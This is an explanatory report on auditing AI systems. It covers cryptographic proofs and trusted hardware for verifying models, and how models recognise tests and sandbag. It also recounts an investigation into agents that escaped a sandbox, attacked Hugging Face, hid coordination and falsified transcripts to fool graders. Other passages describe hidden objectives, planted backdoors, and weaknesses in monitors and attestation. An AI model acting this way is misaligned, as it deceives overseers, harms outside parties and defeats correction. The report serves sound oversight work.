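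*zkLLMPoT* (2026) goes further for language models by proving how well a committed model scores on inputs the auditor chose. Proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A full safety test would take far longer, because each proof covers only a single 512-token evaluation and leaves out some of its operations.

Proofs of ordinary answers have advanced quickly. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still described them as computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. By November, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) had proved every layer of a 32-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor, at a cost of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. In the same month Anthropic, with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, released a prototype called FlashProve (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources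 FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. The table compares both systems with zkLLM, an earlier system, using a measurement from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

| System | Model size | What one proof covers | Time to prove | Time to check |
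|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | One inference | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | Part of one 512-token evaluation | 131 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds |
| Sable | 32 billion | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 19 seconds |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | A request of 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on average, in batches | 17 seconds |

The hardware, security levels and inputs differ, so the table shows only roughly how much the methods have improved. FlashProve still needs about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary software to process the same text, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

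Sable isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, and so recommends Sable for open models. FlashProve hides the weights, but according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), it handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, far fewer than many real conversations contain, and doesn't cover answers that use random sampling.

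Both systems' proofs also apply to a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, whereas companies normally serve models with floating-point arithmetic. According to Solberg, FlashProve's most likely token differs from that of the 16-bit model at 6.8% or 9.4% of positions, depending on the text. If mismatches were independent, fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers of 100 tokens would match throughout, even at the lower rate. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary software matched the whole-number version at every position.

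An honest developer's normal product could therefore fail the check. To avoid this, the developer could serve the whole-number version to everyone, in which case the auditor should run the safety tests on that version too. Alternatively, the auditor could accept a looser match, but that would make it easier to substitute a different system.

FlashProve's usual setting checks only one token of an answer, though an optional setting checks every token against a looser criterion. Anthropic also doesn't promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the working code agree exactly. An objector who distrusts Anthropic would want someone else to compare the three.

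Developers can reduce the work by proving only a random part of the calculation. Song (2026) proposes this in *FlashProve-Next* for models that run in their normal arithmetic. A check of 105 random steps is practically certain to find an error if half the steps are wrong, but it misses every error about 35% of the time if only 1% are wrong. Song's default settings allow a provider to skip just under half the calculation without failing. These settings would catch a provider that uses a much smaller model for the whole answer, but not one that makes a small change to a safeguard.

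Song's commitment covers hidden prompts and the sampling rule as well as the weights, which is useful for auditing a complete product. The first version leaves out external classifiers, although a developer could commit to those separately. It is too early to rely on the work, because it is a preprint by an independent researcher and its most complete proofs are for a model of only 0.6 billion parameters.

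### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor hashes the software and weights it loads, then signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signed hash, which is called an attestation.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this to safety tests. The model and the auditor's questions go into the protected area, the test runs there, and the chip signs the result together with hashes of everything the test used. The developer doesn't see the questions, and the auditor doesn't see the weights. The public also doesn't have to trust the auditor to report the score correctly.

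This protection slows a model far less than a zero-knowledge proof does. Cai and colleagues ran a model with 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 processor, with and without the protection. With 64 requests at once, the protection reduced output by less than 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second. The wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds.

Attestation requires everyone to trust the chip maker. If someone steals its keys or finds a flaw in its design, they may be able to forge an attestation. An attack called BadRAM, which *Attestable Audits* cites, got around one such protection by tampering with memory modules. Such tampering is a particular concern in an audit because the developer has the most reason to cheat and often has physical control of the machines. A government may also distrust a chip maker based in a rival country.

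*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits where the parties trust only cryptography, and trusted hardware where they are willing to trust the manufacturer. For a large commercial model, trusted hardware currently seems much more practical, at least when the objector thinks the developer might cut corners but would not attack its own chips.

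### From the test to the live product

Suppose a developer claims that its product gives harmful help with fewer than 1% of the hacking requests in an agreed test. The developer publishes a combined hash of the weights, system prompt, classifier and settings. The auditor writes 1,000 requests and publishes a hash of them too, so neither side can change anything after seeing the result.

The test runs on trusted hardware. The chip signs a statement that the system matching the developer's hash gave a specific set of answers to the requests matching the auditor's hash, and that the agreed grading program marked three of those answers as harmful. The auditor can then conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate for similar requests is below about 0.8%.

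When a customer later opens the live product, the customer's software sends a fresh random number, which the chip includes in a signed attestation so that the developer can't reuse an old one. The software checks that the hash matches the one from the audit. The encrypted connection also has to end inside the protected area, because otherwise the developer could use one machine to produce attestations and another to answer customers.

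If the live product doesn't run on such hardware, customers can send a random selection of their answers to the auditor, who asks the developer for a zero-knowledge proof that the audited system produced each one. The developer gave those answers without knowing which would be checked. If it used a different system for 1% of answers, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At FlashProve's 72-fold overhead, proving one answer in 1,000 would add about 7% to the computing time for generating text. The developer would have to serve a version of the system whose answers the method can prove, and the proofs would have to cover the classifier as well as the model.

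If all this works, the objector knows that the audited system gave these answers in the test and is still answering customers. But the signatures and proofs don't show whether the 1,000 requests were the right ones, whether the grading program recognised harmful answers, or whether attackers would try something cleverer. The chip would also sign the results of an irrelevant test, such as one that asked only about cooking. And attestations from the public product don't reveal what else the developer runs internally, which an audit at assurance levels AAL-3 and AAL-4 would have to examine.

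People who inspect source code, as in the disputes over TikTok and Huawei, also have to confirm that the code they read is the code in use. This is harder with an AI product because it may change the following week.

### How long a finding stays valid

Comparing hashes shows whether a system has changed since the audit, but not whether the change matters. Correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt changes the hash as completely as removing every safeguard would. If every change invalidated the audit, it might last only a few days.

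Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when an important condition fails. For example, an auditor might specify that a conclusion about hacking requests holds for six months as long as the weights and classifier stay the same and the model gets no new tools. A new classifier would require another round of jailbreak tests, while a small edit to the system prompt might need only a short statistical comparison.

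The time limit matters even if the system never changes, because someone may discover a new jailbreak or people may start using the product for tasks that nobody tested.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to conduct occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions. They also want new reviews after major releases and automatic monitoring of whatever changes quickly. The monitoring can repeat the statistical tests described above, comparing each day's answers with those saved during the audit. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method intended to make this monitoring cheap enough for large numbers of services. It covers changes such as edited system prompts, further training and quantization.

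Undisclosed changes seem to be common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored commercial services through their token probabilities and identified 37 suspected changes across 29 services from seven providers. All but three involved open-weight models, which customers might expect to be stable. The researchers had no independent record of what had actually changed. The two providers they asked said they could not share details, though one, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly.

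Frequent testing also produces frequent false alarms. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 a year for a product that never changed. A rate of 0.1% would reduce this to about one every three years, but the test would miss more small changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses a very strict threshold, reporting a change only when the measure rises at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This works for sudden changes, but a gradual one could raise the recent average too and go undetected. An auditor should therefore also compare the product's current answers with those from the day of the audit, however old those are.

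An alarm is only a reason for the auditor to look again. Developers could make this easier by announcing updates in advance, so that the auditor can repeat the relevant tests before customers get the new version. The auditor could then concentrate on unannounced changes.

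## When a system or its maker behaves differently under audit

A matching hash shows that customers get the system the auditor tested, but a system can behave differently when someone is testing it. The company may have prepared it for the audit, or the model may have detected the test and changed its behaviour. In the second case the company can be honest, and its staff may be as misled as the auditor.

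### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that passed the official emissions test, in which a car runs on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds. The engine software recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully ran the pollution controls only during the test. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in September 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

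Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy the year before, in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit. They put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road too, so the equipment was probably not at fault.

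The researchers used cars and instruments that Volkswagen did not control, under conditions it had not prepared for, and compared the results with a limit that everyone already accepted. They did not need to read the engine software, or even suspect that it was cheating. But their measurements did not prove fraud, and Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted cheating only after regulators refused to approve its next diesel models without a proper explanation.

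### Misleading answers from a company

Research on automated decisions has found that a company can give an auditor a plausible, harmless explanation for a decision it actually made for another reason. Suppose a bank's system rejects a loan because of the applicant's neighbourhood, and the bank says the applicant's income was too low. If the income was low, nobody can refute the explanation from that case alone. A company can also have its system give good answers to requests that the system recognises as an auditor's and different answers to everyone else.

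The auditor can test the bank's explanation by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in neighbourhood. If the bank approves one and rejects the other, income can't be the reason. The bank must not know which applications are the auditor's, or it could give both the same answer.

Secret queries work for chatbots too. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 requests through the account that the developer set up for the audit, and 1,000 similar ones through ordinary customer accounts. If the product gives 10 harmful answers to the first set and 60 to the second, chance alone would produce so large a gap less than once in a million audits. The gap may still have an innocent explanation, such as different default settings on the two accounts, so the auditor would have to ask the developer about it. The secret requests also have to look like ordinary ones, because a developer could easily spot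 a well-known set of test questions. This is another reason for auditors to keep their questions private, as Bucknall and colleagues recommend.

Data from sources independent of the company can help auditors when querying the system can't. ProPublica could check COMPAS because it got the scores and arrest records from public authorities instead of the vendor. An auditor might compare an AI company's account of an outage or a harmful answer with customers' records. But outsiders have few records of what a developer does with a model internally, and customers can't access a model that the company hasn't released.

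### Models that recognise tests

A model is sandbagging when it deliberately underperforms on a test. This could lead an auditor to conclude that the model can't help with a cyberattack when it can. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is harmless if the model would have behaved the same way anyway, but it can lead the model to sandbag or to behave better than it would in use.

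Apollo Research has observed sandbagging in tests designed to provoke deception. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid having its capabilities removed, so it could better pursue a long-term goal. In another scenario, it submitted falsified measurements to auditors to avoid regulatory violations. How deceptive the model was depended heavily on the goals testers wrote into its instructions, so these results show what it may do under pressure but are weak evidence of how often it does so for customers. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists evidence of sandbagging in a September 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but low rates in GPT-5.4 the following March.

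A developer can be the source of a model's deceptive behavior under audit. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a dishonest developer could train a model to underperform in tests, and that an honest one might cause the same underperformance accidentally by botching an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model was shown 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, and was asked up to five questions about each record, such as whether it seemed to come from a test. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. If one test record and one real record are picked at random, Claude Opus 4.6 gives the test the higher score about 89% of the time, counting ties as half. The weakest models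 reached 76%, and guessing would give 50%. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

Li and colleagues got these figures by asking the models directly, and a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly, which a sandbagging model might not do. The real records came from public sources and may not resemble a particular developer's traffic.

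### Whether awareness changes behaviour

In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published an experiment on whether a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. They edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3 and counted how often it then took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning. The two edits had opposite effects, which suggests that awareness of testing caused the changes, rather than some other disturbance from editing the reasoning. An ordinary test of this model would have found a rate of covert actions little more than half the rate when it wasn't thinking about tests.

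The evidence from newer models is less clear, partly because researchers usually count only the awareness of testing that a model puts into words. Apollo found such statements in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the news site Forkast. The newer model may have noticed fewer tests, or it may have mentioned them less. In Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, the model wrote that it might be in a test in 0.8% of cases, but researchers who examined its activations found signs of awareness in 6.5%. Two measures can also show opposite trends. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that this model expressed more awareness than its recent predecessors on one measure and less on another, though Anthropic thinks the second result is wrong.

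Apollo reported in May 2026 that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had ever observed, so the trend isn't uniformly downward. In February, Apollo had declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Its summary does not explain why, but any auditor who cannot tell whether good behaviour would continue outside the test can reasonably decline.

A test of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how a good result can be unreliable when a model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI gave its models difficult hacking problems and hid a second answer in the test software, where a model would find it only by going beyond the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get this answer most of the time, and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the trap was easy to recognise and that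 Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the attempts.

The objection weakens the result but does not overturn it. A model can think about how it will be graded without noticing the trap, and it may have stayed within its task for good reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls such thinking "metagaming" and reserves "oversight gaming" for cases where the model acts on it in a way that undermines the meaning of the test. But a model would score perfectly here whether it had learned to respect limits or to recognise traps. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

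It is becoming harder for auditors to tell from a model's written reasoning whether it did its best on a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write down anything incriminating, and that it could sandbag without being detected when OpenAI told it to evade the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the sandbagging result means that clean reasoning is weak evidence that a model did its best. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that look beyond the written reasoning.

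### Auditing games

To measure how often auditors catch a deceptive model, researchers need to know the right answer in advance. In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is.

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring system used in its training would reward, including things the system rewarded by mistake. Four teams investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send queries, did not. This supports the case for deeper access, though a single failed team is weak evidence. The game had no comparison model without a hidden objective, so it could not measure how often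 the teams would have raised a false alarm.

Taylor and colleagues at UK AISI included models that did not sandbag in their games. In the main game, auditors received five models. Two sandbagged on certain tests unless the prompt contained a kind of password. The other three performed as well as they could, but two of those had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might arouse suspicion. The auditors could compare each model with a small one they knew did not sandbag.

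In the first phase they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models. They judged only one of the five correctly. They caught one sandbagger and accused all three innocent models, and the one model they considered fit to deploy was the other sandbagger. One of the innocent models was a copy of the very model they were using as a trusted reference, padded with layers that did nothing. The auditors put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%, apparently because they expected more from a model of its size. (The rules required high confidence to win, which probably led them to exaggerate.)

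A probe, a simple detector of signs of deception in a model's activations, correctly pointed to the sandbagging model that the auditors missed. But it also reacted to double negatives in a model that was not sandbagging, and the auditors did not trust it enough to use its result.

In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and could train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed and cleared one innocent model, but wrongly cleared the sandbagger they had already caught. They judged two of the five models correctly. Only one of the three models they accused was guilty, so an accusation would have been a poor reason to withdraw a product. Taylor and colleagues caution that one team and so few models can't establish a reliable error rate. In an easier practice game, the auditors had caught one of two sandbaggers without any false alarms.

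In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran more audits by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models and trained the models not to confess. The behaviours included subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses each time and succeeded if at least one was correct.

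With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised success to 58.0% by having a second model write varied texts for the target to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that used the target's internals did worse. One, which altered activations to make the target more honest, reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the targets often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

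| Game | What the auditors could do | Flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Study the weights and training data | 3 of 3 teams | Not measured |
| Marks and colleagues | Send queries only | 0 of 1 team | Not measured |
| Taylor and colleagues, phase one | Send queries and read activations | 1 of 2 sandbaggers | 3 of 3 innocent models |
| Taylor and colleagues, phase two | Also train the models | 1 of 2 sandbaggers | 2 of 3 innocent models |
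| Sheshadri and colleagues | Ordinary chat | 35.5% of runs | Not measured |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat and the best black-box tool | 58.0% of runs | Not measured |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, hardest quarter of models | Average across all tools | 22.2% of runs | Not measured |

In AuditBench, the agent often had the right evidence but failed to interpret it, so the results are weaker evidence against white-box access than they seem. For one model that faked solutions to programming problems, an internal tool pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles. A human expert or a stronger agent might have followed the clue. White-box tools also helped in some cases. The agent recognised one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable concepts, although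 it did so in 15 of 16 with the best black-box tools.

An auditor with a 58% success rate misses the flaw 42% of the time. If a model has a 50% chance of having a hidden flaw before the audit, and the auditor never raises a false alarm, a clean audit lowers that chance only to about 30%. At the success rate for the hardest models, the chance would still be about 44%. Real audits could do better with more capable auditors. They could also do worse, because flaws that arise naturally may be harder to find than planted ones and a real auditor doesn't get ten guesses.

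### Flaws that no inspection can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved that a dishonest developer can plant a flaw in certain models that no efficient inspection can find, even with access to the weights and training data. Someone who knows a secret can trigger the flaw by slightly changing an input.

The proof assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer. It also covers only some simple networks, in which most of the weights are random and training sets only the last layer. A second result applies to any model, but only against an inspector who can only send queries. Neither result shows that a developer could hide such a flaw in an ordinary large language model from an auditor with white-box access, and neither concerns flaws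 that arise by accident. But they do mean an auditor can't promise in general to find whatever a hostile developer may have planted. An objector who suspects deliberate sabotage would need someone to supervise the training, because inspecting the finished model might not be enough.

### Checks that work on a deceptive model

The auditors in the UK AISI game had trouble identifying the sandbaggers, but they had an effective way to stop the sandbagging. They had a stronger model solve a problem that the disputed model had struggled with, then trained the disputed model on that one solution. The first sandbagger then did better than it had with its password. The auditors ran out of time to try this on hacking puzzles, the second sandbagger's weak subject. Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, and the model's score rose by 35 percentage points.

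The method worked on both sandbagging models. It was less reliable for showing that a model had been sandbagging, because a model that wasn't also gained 10 points on science questions. This matters less in a dispute over what a model can do, because such a gain seriously weakens the claim that the model lacks an ability, whether the model had been hiding the ability or just needed a hint.

Even one example can teach a model something new. Several models became almost perfect at tic-tac-toe this way, because their opponent always made the same moves and they could repeat the winning game. The second sandbagger gained far more from training than the 13 points it gained from its password, so training may have taught it something new too. The auditor also has to train the model on the ability in dispute. Training on other subjects did not improve the second sandbagger's hacking score, and training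 the models to stop refusing requests did not help either of them. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a planted password may be easier to correct than a model that has its own reasons to underperform.

Training a model to behave well or badly can't settle a dispute over what it will choose to do, because the training changes the behaviour the auditor wants to measure. The auditor can instead try to suppress the model's awareness of the test and see whether its behaviour gets worse, as it did with o3.

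Anthropic inhibited the activations associated with awareness of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company reports modest increases in some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions. It suggests that the model may be more willing to assist misuse by real users than the tests implied. Alternatively, wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. It would then do the same with real users, and the original tests would be accurate. Mowshowitz adds that the technique did less to reduce awareness that the model didn't put into words. An auditor therefore has good reason to distrust the original result if behaviour gets worse, but can take only weak reassurance if it doesn't change, since the model may still have recognised the test. None of these experiments measured how often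 the technique would miss a deceptive model.

Outside auditors today can rarely suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. Apollo Research wants developers to give auditors the model's full written reasoning, its activations, permission to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. Apollo argues that if a developer suppresses this awareness in its own tests, outside auditors should be able to do so too.

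Examining what a model does in real use is the closest equivalent to driving a Volkswagen on the road. OpenAI ran Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as for GPT-5.6 Sol. Tasks taken from real work are probably harder to recognise as tests. But OpenAI does not report the monitor's miss rate alongside this result, and Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. An outside auditor could collect conversations from customers who agree to share them. The developer would not choose the sample, and the model would have had no test to recognise. But the sample would include only willing customers and would have to be very large to reveal a rare failure.

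## An investigation after an incident: OpenAI and Hugging Face

Between 8 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. The public wanted to know which models had done it, whether customers were already using any of them, why OpenAI had taken a week to notice, why the agents had attacked another company, and whether the agents had tried to hide it. Outsiders could answer few of these questions, because most of the records were on OpenAI's computers.

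### Six days on the premises

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at the company over three visits, and published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on 26 August. They state that they took no payment from OpenAI, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the analysis. METR and Redwood also reviewed OpenAI's monitoring that summer in a separate project.

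The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had compromised other systems, and whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later.

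The investigators worked mainly from the agents' messages to one another and from about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search the company's systems themselves. Nor could they run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away.

The investigators had the right to describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It allowed them to publish 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report, and removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. The investigators state at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers cannot check this, but the assurance at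 least comes from the investigators rather than from OpenAI.

The investigation was originally planned as two days on the premises, and its findings would have been much weaker if OpenAI had kept to that plan. On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 280 transcripts it had selected. To find out how much was missing, the investigators later took 100 random messages between agents and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the matching transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

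OpenAI then used a simple search, which the investigators could assess, to supply nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. On the third visit, the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to a specific action and six more to a probable author. Accountants similarly test whether a company's books are complete by picking delivery notes and looking for each sale in the accounts. The method works well against careless omissions but is weaker against deliberate ones, because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts and could have removed an item from both.

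### Relying on AI to read the records

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if each had been only one million tokens long, three people reading 300 tokens a minute for eight hours a day would have needed about 12 years to finish them. The investigators therefore read only a small selection themselves and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people, and write up the results.

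GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. It left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent in the transcript. In one case, an agent had given malicious code a harmless-looking description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had the model review the case again, it suggested that the first summary might have been too harsh, because the other agents had approved the plan.

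GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis, but warned that it could have misled them without their noticing. They also worried that reading about agents working together against the rules might encourage it to do the same. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*.

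These problems affect some findings more than others. A simple text search can confirm the number of agents on the message board, with little room for a model's judgement. The number that joined the attack depends on how GPT-5.6 Sol classified their actions, and the account of their motives depends even more on its judgement. A second analysis by a rival company's model would have been useful, though OpenAI might have been reluctant to share its records.

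### What the outsiders added

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose public version has more safeguards than the one used in the test.

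OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. The report drew on the investigation, but the investigators had not seen it and had no mandate to confirm its claims. The two reports agree on the main events and on which models were responsible. They also agree that the agents mostly tried to fool automatic graders rather than people.

The outsiders' most important correction concerned why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the required answers, days before the attack. According to the agents' written reasoning, they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the answers, and most attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so they could have passed without attacking anyone. Hugging Face's investigators, who could see what the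 agents did on its systems, thought the agents were looking for solutions to the test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI's technical report also describes an attempt to find or steal solutions.

The evidence for this motive is good but not conclusive. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the scoring program to be the main motive for about 60 of the 100, but the investigators did not have time to check its classifications closely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supports their conclusion, since it acknowledges that many agents continued the attack although they already had the answers. Hiding the solutions better would therefore not have removed the main reason for the attack.

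The outsiders also clarified what OpenAI had told the agents to do. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the company's report omits the prompt. Wijk and colleagues do not reproduce it either, but they report that OpenAI told each agent to use one specified software flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Only three to six considered alerting a person, and none did.

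OpenAI's report describes warning signs that the outsiders could not investigate. Agents began leaving one another messages in May, and late that month an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the hacking test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing on 7 July, the day before the agents escaped again. These facts are probably true, since OpenAI had little reason to invent something so embarrassing, but nobody outside the company has published a check of whether the list is complete.

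### Falsified transcripts

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified entries. The agents had found ways to make a transcript show a different command from the one that had run. In one trial, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". The agents were apparently preparing to fool the scoring program, but the human investigators also had to rely on the altered transcripts.

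OpenAI's report states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors use. Both reports can be right only if these logs differ from the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators. Wijk and colleagues could not address the discrepancy because they had not read OpenAI's report.

All the falsifications the investigators found were small trials and easy to recognise. They saw no sign of more ambitious ones, and would have expected to find some intermediate attempts if those existed. But the count of 96 is probably too low. An earlier search for deception had missed all the falsified entries, and the later one missed a case the investigators already knew about. Skilful falsifications would also be the hardest to find.

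The records had other weaknesses. Most transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity, and the investigators had to estimate when individual actions took place. OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored them, so the agents could have deleted some first. Wijk and colleagues think this is unlikely, but they had no transcripts from the days after 13 July, when deleting messages would have been easiest.

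Logs lose much of their advantage over a company's statements if the system under investigation can alter them. A developer can be honest and still hand over a false record, as OpenAI presumably did here. An auditor who relies on logs therefore needs to know whether the agents could have reached them, and should ask the developer to store a copy where the agents can't reach it.

Another organisation's records are a useful check. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July. Falsifying a transcript at OpenAI would not have changed Hugging Face's records, although those records could not show what the agents did inside OpenAI.

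The falsifications were also easier to find because the agents discussed them in their written reasoning, which they do not seem to have altered. Future investigators may not have this help, because OpenAI's later model Astra is less likely to write down anything incriminating.

### Who set the terms

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, and others criticised OpenAI for setting the scope and terms of the investigation. The terms do not seem to have distorted the answers to the seven questions much. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and the extra transcripts led to findings awkward for the company. Wijk and colleagues describe OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and the investigation as an excellent precedent. But the scope kept the investigators from judging OpenAI's conduct. They could report what the agents did on 11 July, for example, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped the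 test on 27 June.

The investigators also admit they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their decisions while drafting, editing and redacting it. They stand by their conclusions, but this conflict is arguably a bigger problem than the redactions because readers can't tell which passages it affected.

### What a full investigation would need

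The day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes what the proposal would require, and the investigators at OpenAI had only part of it.

| What METR wants for a full investigation | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model |
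| Complete transcripts or test environments | Most of the relevant transcripts from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | No access to training data |
| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data | None |
| Weeks or months | Six days on the premises |

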